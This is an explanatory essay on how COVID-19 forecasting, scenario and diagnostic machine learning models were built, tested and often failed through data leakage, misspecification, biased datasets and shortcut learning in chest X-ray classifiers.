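# What pandemic-era machine learning models teach about AI in urgent public decisions

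## What the models were asked to do and how a model can fail

COVID-19 spread across most of the world in the first three months of 2020, and doctors and governments had to act on it before anyone had studied it properly. Researchers tried to help by building models. A model is a set of mathematical rules, usually a computer program, that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as the chance that a patient has the disease or the number of hospital beds a region will need in two weeks. Some were machine learning models in the strict sense, meaning that the program derived its rules from thousands of examples. Others were mechanistic models, whose builders specified how infection passes from one person to the next, then adjusted the unknown quantities until the output matched the recorded cases or deaths. Many combined elements of both approaches. With all of these models, people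 might act on the estimates before there was time to check them.

Whether such a model worked depends on what people wanted from it, and they wanted four rather different things.

### Four tasks and how to test them

Some models were meant to help with diagnosis or with triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. For example, a breathless patient arrives at a hospital in April 2020, and a program reads the chest X-ray and returns a score for COVID-19 before the laboratory result is back. Hundreds of models for diagnosis and prognosis appeared, and a "living" review in the BMJ was updated for years as new papers came out. To build such a model, researchers collect records of patients whose condition they already know and split them into training data and test data. The program learns from the training data. The researchers hold back the test data until the end, then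 use them to check how well the finished program does on patients who are new to it.

Researchers often report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). If every patient who has the disease is paired with every patient who does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the program gives the patient with the disease the higher score. For example, if three infected patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two uninfected patients score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The program ranks five correctly and fails only on 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so a program could reach 1 and still overstate everyone's risk.

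A good AUC on held-back patients from one hospital is also weak evidence that a model will work at another. Checking that requires external validation, which means testing the finished model on people, places or periods not used to build it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues found that pneumonia models trained on one hospital's X-rays did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

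Forecasts predict what will happen over the next few weeks. On 20 March 2020, SPI-M-O, the committee of academic modellers that reported to the UK government's scientific advisers, issued its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020). The statement put the doubling time of intensive-care cases at three to five days and said London was very likely to run out of intensive-care capacity before April, even if further restrictions began that day. New measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions, so they could not change the next ten days much. That lag is a large part of why short-term forecasts are possible. Beyond a few weeks, policy and behaviour start to affect the outcome, and the forecaster has to guess those too.

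Testing a forecast is simple but slow, since it means recording the forecast with a date, waiting, and comparing it with what happened. Since spring 2020, platforms called forecast hubs have done this by collecting dated forecasts from many teams in one format and scoring them later.

Much of this work depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If R is 2, ten infections lead to twenty, then forty. If R is 0.7, ten lead to seven, then about five, and the outbreak dies away. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), evidence to the UK's public inquiry from the leader of Imperial College London's COVID-19 team, matches an initial R of 2 to a doubling time of 5 days and an R of 2.6 to one of 3.8 days. Small differences like this compound, so over thirty days infections would grow 64-fold at the lower R and nearly 240-fold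 at the higher. R can't be observed directly and has to be estimated with a model. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official UK report for future chief medical and scientific advisers, notes that the published estimates reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier.

A scenario projection estimates what would happen if certain conditions held. SPI-M-O (2020), a planning paper dated 25 March, described an optimistic scenario from the University of Warwick in which school-age mixing fell to around 30% of normal, workplace mixing to around 65% and most other mixing to 25%, while mixing at home rose to 125%. Warwick's and Imperial's models both projected around 10,000 deaths in the first wave. The actual toll was far higher. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling in which locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths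 in England alone.

The death count alone doesn't show whether both models were badly wrong. People may have mixed more than the scenario assumed, far more of them may have been infected at the start than anyone knew, or the models may have converted mixing into deaths incorrectly. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction and a scenario projection as a conditional one. If Y is the outcome and A is the set of conditions, a forecaster states P(Y), which can be checked against the observed outcome. A scenario modeller states P(Y | A), which can't be checked this way if A never happens. For much the same reason, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scores forecasts but not scenarios.

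Scenarios can still be tested to some extent. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first identified the scenarios that had stayed close to reality. They discarded every week after an unforeseen variant had taken over, then kept only the scenarios closest to the vaccination rates and variant properties that occurred. That left 31% of the material. In those weeks, the typical model's 95% ranges for hospitalisations contained the true figure about 42% of the time, a shortfall due mostly to the models rather than the scenarios' assumptions. Runge and colleagues argue that if a set of scenarios spans the main uncertainties and someone gives each one a probability, the weighted mixture becomes a forecast that can be scored. Modellers usually do not supply these probabilities.

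During the emergency, SPI-M-O relied on a less demanding check: it asked at least two groups, and nearly always three or more, to model the same question independently. This catches coding errors but is much less effective at exposing an assumption that all the groups share, as the agreement between Warwick and Imperial on 10,000 deaths illustrates.

Models were also used to estimate the effects of measures already taken. *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (2020) fitted a simple epidemic model to German case counts from that spring and looked for dates when the rate of spread changed. It credited the first government intervention with cutting daily growth from 30% to 12%, and the next with cutting it to 2%.

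The difficulty here is confounding, which occurs when something else changes along with the measure and its effect mixes with the measure's own. Ferguson gives the example of school closures in spring 2020, whose effect he still found hard to judge three years later. England's first lockdown closed schools and brought R down to 0.6 or 0.7. The November 2020 lockdown left them open and brought R below 1, but not as low. Open schools may explain the difference. But by November schools had adapted their buildings and routines, which would make closing them matter less, and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading, which would make any lockdown look less effective.

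Nobody can observe what would have happened in Germany without its bans, so an estimate of their effect can't later be checked against a true value. Randomised trials would avoid this problem, but researchers have rarely run them on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), the measures other than drugs or vaccines that aim to slow spread. Researchers therefore rely mostly on sensitivity analysis, in which they repeat the work with other reasonable choices to see whether the estimate changes.

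### Leakage, misspecification and haste

Three explanations come up again and again when pandemic models disappoint, and each should leave a different trace.

Data leakage occurs when a model has information in testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its measured performance too high. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. In some, researchers fail to keep training and test data separate. They may have no test set, leave copies of the same record in both sets, or choose the model's inputs after looking at the whole dataset. Sometimes an input reveals the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The test cases can also be wrong for the claim, as when a model meant for new patients is tested on new samples from patients in the training data. Shortcuts often inflate test results in a similar way. A shortcut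 is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. If the test images come from the same hospitals, they carry the same markings.

Leakage shows up as a high score that drops sharply on clean data. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks in published models of civil war, the complex machine learning methods no longer did substantially better than logistic regression, a statistical technique decades older. None of the errors could be spotted by reading the papers. A medical model's score can also drop at a new hospital because the patients there are different, so the best evidence of leakage comes from fixing the leak and testing again on the same kind of patient.

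A model is misspecified when its assumptions do not match the process that produced the data. For example, the UK's cumulative case count rose from 319 on 9 March 2020 to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days if growth was steadily exponential. This calculation assumes that testing found the same share of infections on both dates, but the share changed because testing was expanding fast. Ferguson thinks such calculations somewhat overstated the speed of the epidemic. Using hospital admissions, he estimated a doubling time of 3.7 days from one week's data and 4.2 days from comparing two weeks.

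So one sign of misspecification is an estimate that moves when the assumptions move. The Imperial team's technical note, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), has an early instance. If the model gives every measure the same effect in every country, lockdown is the only one whose effect the data can pin down, and the authors let one effect vary between countries for that reason. The other sign is errors with a pattern. A sound forecasting model misses high about as often as it misses low. One that always extends the current trend will run too low as a wave takes off and too high as it turns, wave after wave. Strict separation of training and test data does nothing to prevent either. (Patterned errors can come from bad data too, so this sign is suggestive and no more.)

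Leakage and misspecification are defects in a model or in its test, whereas haste is a condition that people work under, and it can produce both. A team in a hurry may pool public X-ray collections without checking for duplicates. It may also run out of time to try other assumptions. Ferguson says that the team behind Imperial's Report 9, its influential scenario study of 16 March 2020, had time for only limited sensitivity analysis. Leakage and haste can both explain the same failure, because a team in a hurry may not notice the leakage that makes its model fail.

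Showing that haste harmed COVID-19 research requires comparing it with similar research done without time pressure. Finding leakage in a COVID-19 paper is not enough, because leakage is also common in unhurried research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) count 294 affected papers across 17 fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, and the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

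The comparison is itself confounded, because pandemic researchers had both less time and much less data than usual. A team that took its time in March 2020 would have had the same data as one that rushed. Ferguson defends the early work partly on this basis. He argues that in a fast-moving crisis, best-efforts modelling is far preferable to none, particularly when several groups do it at once.

### The data behind the decisions, 2020 to 2022

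The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published unusually detailed evidence of how limited the early data were. Until late February 2020 the country tested mainly travellers and their contacts, so it could hardly detect infections in anyone else. Minutes of the government's emergency committee show that on 16 March ministers heard of 35 confirmed deaths, 20 more not yet announced, and 55 cases in intensive care.

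With so little data, Ferguson and a colleague had estimated infections from deaths. If 1% of infected people die, one death implies about 100 people infected at least two weeks earlier. The epidemic might have grown tenfold in those two weeks, so one death implies roughly 1,000 current infections. The advisers based their 10 March estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 UK cases on this reasoning. Ferguson now thinks that range was almost certainly much too low, because surveillance at the time probably missed many of the deaths as well. He calculates that the 11 March case list lacked more than 90% of the COVID-19 patients then in hospital. The epidemic was about two weeks further along than the list indicated.

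| Date | Decision or event | What the modellers had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2020 | UK modelling groups receive their first detailed case data | 116 of the 164 cases reported by then, all but 8 of them travellers or their contacts | Ferguson |
| 16 March 2020 | UK government advises distancing and household quarantine | The first systematic hospital data, which arrive the same day | UK Covid-19 Inquiry; Ferguson |
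| 23 March 2020 | First UK lockdown | About a week of hospital counts, with roughly a tenth of NHS trusts missing before 21 March | Ferguson |
| May 2020 | General community testing begins | The first national survey of how many people are currently infected | Ferguson |
| 5 November 2020 | Second lockdown in England | Weekly estimates of R from several models combined | UK Covid-19 Inquiry; *Chapter 5* |
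| Spring 2021 | England leaves its third lockdown in steps | Scenarios, with vaccine effectiveness and public behaviour still uncertain | *Chapter 5* |
| Late 2021 to mid-2022 | Omicron wave; more than 30,000 people die with COVID-19 in the UK | At first, reports from South Africa of apparently milder illness | UK Covid-19 Inquiry; *Chapter 5* |

Data improved greatly after the first spring, but each new variant made some of what people had learned obsolete. When Omicron appeared, nobody could tell whether it would be as mild in the UK as it appeared to be in South Africa, because the UK population was older and had a different history of infection and vaccination. Howerton and colleagues report that unforeseen variants made the US hub's scenarios out of date after 22 weeks on average. Omicron did this to one set before the hub could publish it.

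## Systematic reviews of models for diagnosis and prognosis

In a systematic review, researchers choose their search terms and standards in advance, collect every paper that qualifies, and usually have two people judge each one separately. Two such reviews cover most of the early models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting how a patient would fare.

The larger review is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* by Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), a living review in the BMJ that was updated four times before it closed in July 2022. The reviewers screened 126,978 titles and kept 412 studies, which described 731 new models or validations of existing ones. The final version analyses the 606 that concern prognosis. The reviewers had stopped following the 125 diagnostic models because ordinary COVID-19 tests became widely available after the summer of 2020, which removed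 much of the need for them. They rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk of bias, meaning that the study's design was likely to distort the performance it reported. They rated the risk unclear for 32 and low for 29.

### How the verdict changed

The review's successive versions give a rough history of the field. The figures for the second update come from the summary in *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, a later modelling paper.

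| Version | Models and validations | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| First version, April 2020 | 31 | All high |
| Update 1, spring 2020 | 66 | All high |
| Update 2, July 2020 | 145 | All 50 prognostic models "highly biased" |
| Update 3, January 2021 | 232 | 226 high, 6 unclear |
| Final version, July 2022 | 606, prognostic only | 545 high, 32 unclear, 29 low |

The increase from none to 29 came from only five papers. The tables in Wynants and colleagues show that 22 of the 29 are validations from a single study, which tested existing models on 411 patients at one UK centre. The other seven are new models from four papers, and four of them are versions of QCovid, a UK tool for estimating risk in the general population. Researchers had built 381 new prognostic models, so about 2% earned a low rating.

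Some modelling practices improved between the third update of the review by Wynants and colleagues and its final version. The share of models with a plot comparing predicted with actual risk rose from 10% to 26%, and the share with a high risk of bias from the choice of patients fell from 42% to 18%. Part of that fall must reflect a change in what the reviewers counted, because they had dropped the diagnostic models, many of which had badly chosen comparison patients. They had also stopped adding preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The median study size rose only slightly, from 338 patients to 414.

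### How reviewers judge risk of bias

Both reviews used PROBAST, the "prediction model risk of bias assessment tool", which was published in 2019, before the pandemic began. Its 20 questions fall into four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

The reviewers check whether a study's participants resemble the people on whom doctors would use the model. A model meant to detect COVID-19 among people arriving with a cough and fever has to be tested on such people, including the many who turn out to have something else. In their first update, Wynants and colleagues describe a screening model whose comparison patients all had viral pneumonia. Of the 75 imaging models in the third update, 55 used data collected in an unsuitable or unclear way, for example by selecting infected and uninfected patients separately.

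Prognostic studies more often erred by excluding patients whose outcome was not yet known. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, and when researchers extract the data, 20 have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still on the ward. If the researchers exclude the patients still on the ward, mortality appears to be 40% (20 of the other 50). If ten of the excluded patients later die, the true figure is 30%. Excluding them probably also makes prediction look easier, since the remaining patients died or recovered quickly. Five studies in the first update did this, which partly explains why death rates in the early mortality studies ranged from 8% to 59%.

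Reviewers use the questions on predictors to check that the model uses only information a doctor would have at the time. One early mortality study took each patient's last available measurements from the hospital record, although doctors would need the prediction much sooner. A blood result from a patient's final day is a strong sign of whether the patient is dying. The reviewers could see this data leakage because the paper described it. In the final version of the review, they rated only 4% of models at high risk of bias on predictors, but for another 32% the papers were too vague to judge.

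The outcome domain covers what the model was trained to predict. Three early US models for predicting hospital admission with COVID-19 used insurance claims from 2015 and 2016. No patient in the data had COVID-19, so the researchers substituted admissions for pneumonia, influenza and similar illnesses. In another study, fever was both a predictor and part of the case definition, so the model was bound to appear somewhat accurate.

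Wynants and colleagues rated 87% of models at high risk of bias for their analysis, compared with 18% for participants and 17% for outcome. The most common fault, affecting 67%, was too few patients. The number of patients who had the event being predicted matters most, and the median study had 74. A common rule of thumb is at least ten events for every candidate predictor, so 74 events would support about seven predictors, and many teams tried far more. A model built on too few events fits chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting, and then performs worse on new patients. One team built a model of severe disease from 105 children, eight of whom were severely ill, tested it on the same children and reported perfect classification.

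Calibration was the other common gap. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk of death die. The AUC, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the "C index" many of these papers report, doesn't measure this. A Chinese mortality model by Xie and colleagues had an AUC of 0.98 on patients from another centre, yet its predicted risks were too high for patients in little danger and too low for those in most danger. A doctor using those percentages to ration intensive-care beds would have been misled about both groups.

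Scarce data explains only some of this. Nobody could have had data on thousands of patients in February 2020, but checking calibration and handling missing data properly require no patients beyond those a team already has. Even so, 48% of the models did not handle missing data properly. A quarter of the models were at low risk of bias on everything except analysis, so their makers had collected suitable data and then analysed it poorly. It is unclear from the reviews whether they lacked time or training.

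PROBAST is also a strict test. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest*, a review from another field, rates a domain at high risk of bias if any answer in it is "no" or "probably no", and rates the whole study at high risk if any domain is. If a study had a 90% chance of passing each of the 20 questions independently, it would pass all of them about one time in eight. The BMJ review's first update rated eight imaging studies at high risk on analysis only because they lacked a calibration check. Without that criterion, six would have been rated unclear and two low.

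### X-ray and CT models, and Frankenstein datasets

The second review, published in 2021, covers only machine learning models that read chest X-rays or CT scans. The reviewers found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. They kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and 320 after reading the full texts. They then rejected 258 of these because the methods were not documented well enough to repeat, leaving 62. Among the rejected papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, 61% did not explain how the final model was chosen.

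That left 62 papers, and the reviewers judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. They rated 55 papers at high risk of bias in at least one domain and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one. Reported accuracies for the X-ray models ranged from 88% to 99%, but 48 of the 62 papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Only 13 published their code.

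The detailed findings cover only the 62 best-documented papers, although people sometimes quote this result as if all 415 had failed the same assessment. The reviewers say that excluding 258 papers at the last stage was not a judgement on the quality of their models, and they note that several were good papers in leading journals.

Many of the problems came from the images. Over half of the 62 papers used public collections, many of which accepted images from anyone without proof that the patient had COVID-19. Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a pneumonia collection whose patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Experiments on X-ray models have since tested how heavily they relied on such shortcuts.

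The reviewers use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. Suppose dataset B includes all of dataset A, along with images from elsewhere. A team that trains a program on A and then, in good faith, tests it on B as an outside source is testing it partly on its own training images. One of the 62 papers did almost exactly this, reporting an external validation on a dataset that already contained both of its training datasets. In another case, the compilers of a public dataset merged several collections without realising that one of them already included another.

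This is data leakage, and it defeats external validation, the check that should expose it, because contaminated test data makes the results look strong. Even a careful reader of the paper would not notice unless they knew the history of each collection. In a milder version of the problem, hundreds of teams compete for the best score on the same public images, and the field as a whole can overfit to those images even if each team keeps its own test data separate.

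The reviewers blame the urgency of the pandemic for the use of datasets with such obvious flaws. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of imaging papers produced without that urgency.

### The models that held up

In their third update, Wynants and colleagues named two models as promising, although both were still rated "unclear". One was a diagnostic model by Jehi and colleagues, built on data from 11,672 US patients. Its AUC was 0.84 at new centres, but its online calculator did not match its published equation. The other was the 4C Mortality Score, which estimates the chance that a patient admitted with COVID-19 will die in hospital.

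Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, built the score from the records of 35,463 patients, about a third of whom had died. The score adds points for eight things that staff can establish when a patient arrives: age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness, and two blood measurements, urea and C reactive protein. The total runs from 0 to 21. The team tested the score on 22,361 patients admitted afterwards. Of those with 15 points or more, 62% died, compared with 1% of those with 3 or fewer. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 for fifteen older scores on the same task, and the predicted risks closely matched the actual ones.

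An AUC of 0.77 is lower than the 0.98s and 0.99s in other papers, but there are good reasons to believe it. Knight and colleagues recruited consecutive patients at 260 hospitals, so they had over 11,000 deaths to work with, while the typical study had a few dozen events. They could start on 6 February 2020 because an international consortium had already agreed a protocol for studying severe new infections, including which illnesses to record. They also handled unresolved patients sensibly, leaving out anyone admitted in the four weeks before they extracted the data and counting people still without an outcome after four weeks as not having died.

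Knight and colleagues deliberately kept the score simple so that staff could add it up at the bedside, sorting measurements such as age into bands. Wynants and colleagues object that this throws information away, though they accept that the ranking was about as good as a more flexible model's. Their unclear rating also reflects doubt about how Knight's team converted points into percentage risks.

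*Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* followed 76,588 patients through the UK's second wave, from August 2020 to February 2021. It reports an AUC of 0.78 and predicted risks that needed no adjustment, even though about 17% of patients died, compared with 30% in the original test group.

De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on about 47,000 patients in 18 countries. The 4C score was best at ranking patients by risk, with an average AUC of 0.80, but on average 29% fewer patients died than it predicted. They calculated that deaths in a new hospital system could plausibly range from a fifth of the predicted number to more than double it. A doctor can still use such a score to judge which of two patients is in more danger, but its percentages need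 refitting to local data before anyone relies on them.

The final BMJ list of adequate models at low risk of bias has the four QCovid models and four models for patients: PRIEST, for emergency departments; the ISARIC4C Deterioration model; Carr's model; and Xie's. It doesn't include the 4C Mortality Score, which came from the same consortium as the Deterioration model. PRIEST, the Deterioration model and Carr's model had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80 when their makers tested them at new centres. The median for all the models for COVID-19 patients was 0.81, so the most trustworthy studies reported slightly worse results than the typical one.

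### What a high rating can and cannot show

Xie's model is on that list even though the study that introduced it was rated at high risk of bias. Its developers had data on 299 patients and left out those whose outcome was unknown. When independent researchers tested the model on the 411 UK patients, its AUC was 0.76, down from 0.98 in the original study. The reviewers were right to warn about the original figure, but the model was still one of the two best in that test at predicting death. The AUC of Huang and colleagues' model for predicting severe illness fell further, from 0.99 on its own training patients to 0.67, although the UK test used a somewhat different outcome. In the same study, NEWS2, a general warning score that hospitals used before the pandemic, predicted deterioration within one day (AUC 0.78) as well as the best COVID-19 model predicted it within fourteen days.

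Larger-scale evidence comes from outside COVID-19. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether risk-of-bias ratings predict how well models perform on new patients. Models rated at high risk of bias lost a median of 11.7% of their ability to tell patients apart, compared with 0.9% for low-risk models. The rating is therefore much more informative about a group of models than about any single one, because at least a quarter of the high-risk models did no worse on new patients than before.

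Venema and colleagues also rated about 95% of the 556 models in their registry at high risk of bias, compared with 90% in the BMJ review, so it is hard to attribute the BMJ figure to the pandemic. Haste may still have made models worse, because a rating that nearly every model receives can't show whether rushed models have more serious flaws. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, which pooled 139 reviews, also found low agreement between people applying PROBAST to the same studies.

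Reviewers can also assess only what a paper reports. Of the 381 new prognostic models in the BMJ review, 69% were published without the underlying equation. Data leakage may not be visible in a paper's text, as Kapoor and Narayanan found with the civil war models, so the reviews probably undercount it. The reviews also omit models that hospitals used without publishing anything, and Wynants and colleagues know of several. The number of flawed papers is therefore a poor guide to how many patients had a flawed model used in their care.

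### Whether practice has improved since

Reviews from 2024 to 2026 show little sign of general improvement. *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a 2024 review of models for patients who have had a blocked heart artery opened, rated all 23 of its studies at high risk of bias, although 22 had appeared after 2019. In 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Lymphoma Histopathology* reviewed 41 models that read tissue images for a type of blood cancer and found none at low risk. The risk was unclear for 28 of them, so the main problem was reporting. *Risk prediction models for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, from 2026, rated about half its studies at high risk, again mostly because of small samples and missing calibration.

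None of these fields was working against an epidemic, and the faults are largely those of spring 2020. The metareview likewise found that risk of bias had stayed fairly stable over the years, even as methodologists published more guidance. (TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline, and PROBAST now both have versions for AI, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI.)

*Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, from November 2026, is the one clear exception. It rated ten of its 15 patient-level models at low risk, and all 15 at low risk on both predictors and outcome. Researchers in that field may do better work, but raters agree so poorly that some of the gap between ten out of 15 and none out of 41 may come from who did the rating.

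## Experiments on what the diagnostic models had learned

Authors can't report a shortcut they never noticed, so researchers usually have to run the model to find one. They cover part of an image, alter a detail or change which patients are in the test, then see what happens to the score. Several teams did this with models that read chest X-rays, and a UK team did it with models that classify recordings of coughs and speech.

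### How a model can score 90% without detecting disease

Suppose hospital A takes most of a city's COVID-19 patients, so that 90% of its X-rays are positive, compared with 10% at hospital B. A model learns to tell the hospitals apart, perhaps from the lettering on the images, and learns nothing about lungs. It labels every image from A positive and every image from B negative. On a test set with 1,000 images from each hospital, it gets 900 right from each, for an accuracy of 90%.

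The AUC is also 0.90. If we pair infected patients with uninfected ones at random, in 81% of pairs the infected patient comes from A and the uninfected one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 1% of pairs the hospitals are reversed, and the model ranks the patients incorrectly. In the remaining 18% both patients come from the same hospital, so the model gives them equal scores, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking.

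The model might then be used at a third hospital, where half the patients are infected and the lettering has nothing to do with who is ill. Whether it labels everyone there positive or everyone negative, its accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5.

A tester can reveal the problem using only hospitals A and B, by picking equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients from each. The model's accuracy then drops to 50%. Holding back test images without matching them this way doesn't reveal the problem, because those images carry the same lettering. But matching works only if each hospital has both kinds of patient. Joseph Janizek, who helped run the best-known X-ray experiments, described the extreme case in a 2021 article from his department, the University of Washington's Allen School. In what he calls "worst-case confounding", all the positive images come from one dataset and all the negatives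 from another. Matching is then impossible, and the usual statistical corrections fail too. Many of the early X-ray models had training data very close to this.

### X-rays with the lungs covered

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easily a program could recognise where an X-ray came from. They used four public collections: two large general ones, a set of 5,863 children's X-rays, and the repository of COVID-19 images that most early papers relied on, which then held 144 usable images. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the middle with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, hiding most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, a fairly simple neural network, to identify which collection each image came from.

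The edges of the images were enough to tell any two collections apart, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.999. An AUC of about 0.5 would have meant that the edges held no information about which collection an image came from.

The COVID-19 collection was the hardest to recognise. With the largest square, the network correctly identified only 88 of the collection's 144 images, and the AUCs stayed high mainly because the network seldom assigned other images to that collection. Maguolo and Nanni suspect that the other collections each have a uniform look, while the COVID-19 repository doesn't because doctors all over the world uploaded to it. A model could therefore do well by recognising the negative images and calling everything else COVID-19.

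Their second experiment supports this. They again covered the lungs and trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, but kept one of the other collections only for testing. The AUC was 0.68 or 0.62, depending on which general collection they left out of training. When they left out the children's X-rays, it was 0.36 to 0.42, worse than guessing. The network had learned what the other two collections of negatives looked like, and the children's images resembled neither, so it tended to rank them as more likely to be COVID-19 than the actual COVID-19 images.

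These results show that the images contained information a model could exploit, but not that a model which could see the whole image did so. Still, Maguolo and Nanni suggest that anyone using the COVID-19 repository should also report how well a model recognises the source. This check takes little extra work and requires no new patients. They first posted the paper in April 2020, so even teams in a hurry could have run the check for most of that year.

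### Children as healthy controls

Many teams used the children's X-rays as healthy controls for adult patients. In one early study that Maguolo and Nanni describe, Narin and colleagues took 50 COVID-19 images from the repository and 50 healthy ones from the children's collection, and reported 98% accuracy.

The collection was convenient for teams because it was free and already labelled, having been released for a competition in 2017. But in an emergency department for adults, a program that had learned only to tell adults from children would label almost every patient as infected. It would miss few cases, but it would be useless for triage because it would rule out almost nobody.

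Narin's team tested its model by cross-validation, splitting the data into several parts and holding back each part in turn. This is normally a sensible precaution with 100 images, but in this case every part had the same flaw.

### Markers, shoulders and a second hospital

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what information the models used to detect COVID-19. Papers on X-ray models usually explained how to build the model but didn't provide the finished program, so the team trained its own versions using the common method. It trained hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

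"AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" trained models on two datasets of chest X-rays. The first copied what most papers had done, combining 408 COVID-19 images from the public repository with 112,120 negatives from a single US hospital before the pandemic. The second was meant to be cleaner, with 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives that all came from the Valencia region of Spain and had been published by one research team. The paper tested each model on held-back images from its own dataset and on images from the other one.

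| Training data | AUC on held-back images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Repository positives, US hospital negatives | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Positives and negatives from Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say that the model lost half of its predictive performance in the first drop, by which they mean that its margin over chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School article says that accuracy halved, which would have left the model guessing. The Valencia result surprised the researchers because they had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts.

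A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital for benign reasons, and the researchers checked a few. Very flexible models might be more prone to pick up irrelevant detail, so they tried simpler ones, including logistic regression, but the drop was no smaller. The repository's images came largely from figures in scientific papers, which tend to show striking cases, whereas many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory but may have had normal-looking X-rays. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

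The researchers then looked for the shortcuts directly, using saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image's edges, the diaphragm, or the "L" or "R" that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of that letter differed between the positive and negative collections.

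A second method used generative networks, which learn to redraw one kind of image so that it looks like another. When these networks redrew COVID-negative X-rays to look positive, they clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but they also changed the letters and the brightness of the borders. The diagnostic models generally classified the redrawn images as positive, so the models may have learned something about the disease as well as the shortcuts.

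The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The team swapped the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The model's odds that the infected patient had COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, and its odds for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the infected patient's result as much as the marker swap had, and only about four in 1,000 did so for the uninfected patient. The team also noticed that patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners raised the odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold. Each of these figures comes from a single image, so they show that a marker or posture can determine the model's prediction, but not how often this happens.

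DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease, a slightly stronger claim than their experiments support. The models lost about half of their margin over chance at the new hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that also worked there. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, so if infected patients are more often men at both the original and new hospitals, a model can use sex and still do well on an external test. The team didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

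*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published designs, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVID-Net, which largely answers the objection that the other experiments tested imitations. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but they did far worse on outside images and could not distinguish the categories of patient in realistic hospital data. Even when DarkCovidNet correctly gave one COVIDx patient a 94% chance of COVID-19, the saliency map didn't show the pattern in the lungs that a radiologist would look for.

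### Coughs, speech and who volunteers

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that software could detect COVID-19 from recordings of people coughing, breathing or speaking, and 44 of them gave scores above 0.90. Such a test would have been very useful because anyone with a phone could take it. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) reports that count and a much larger study that the team ran as part of the UK government's pandemic response. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the team collected recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive in a laboratory. Each volunteer read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times and coughed.

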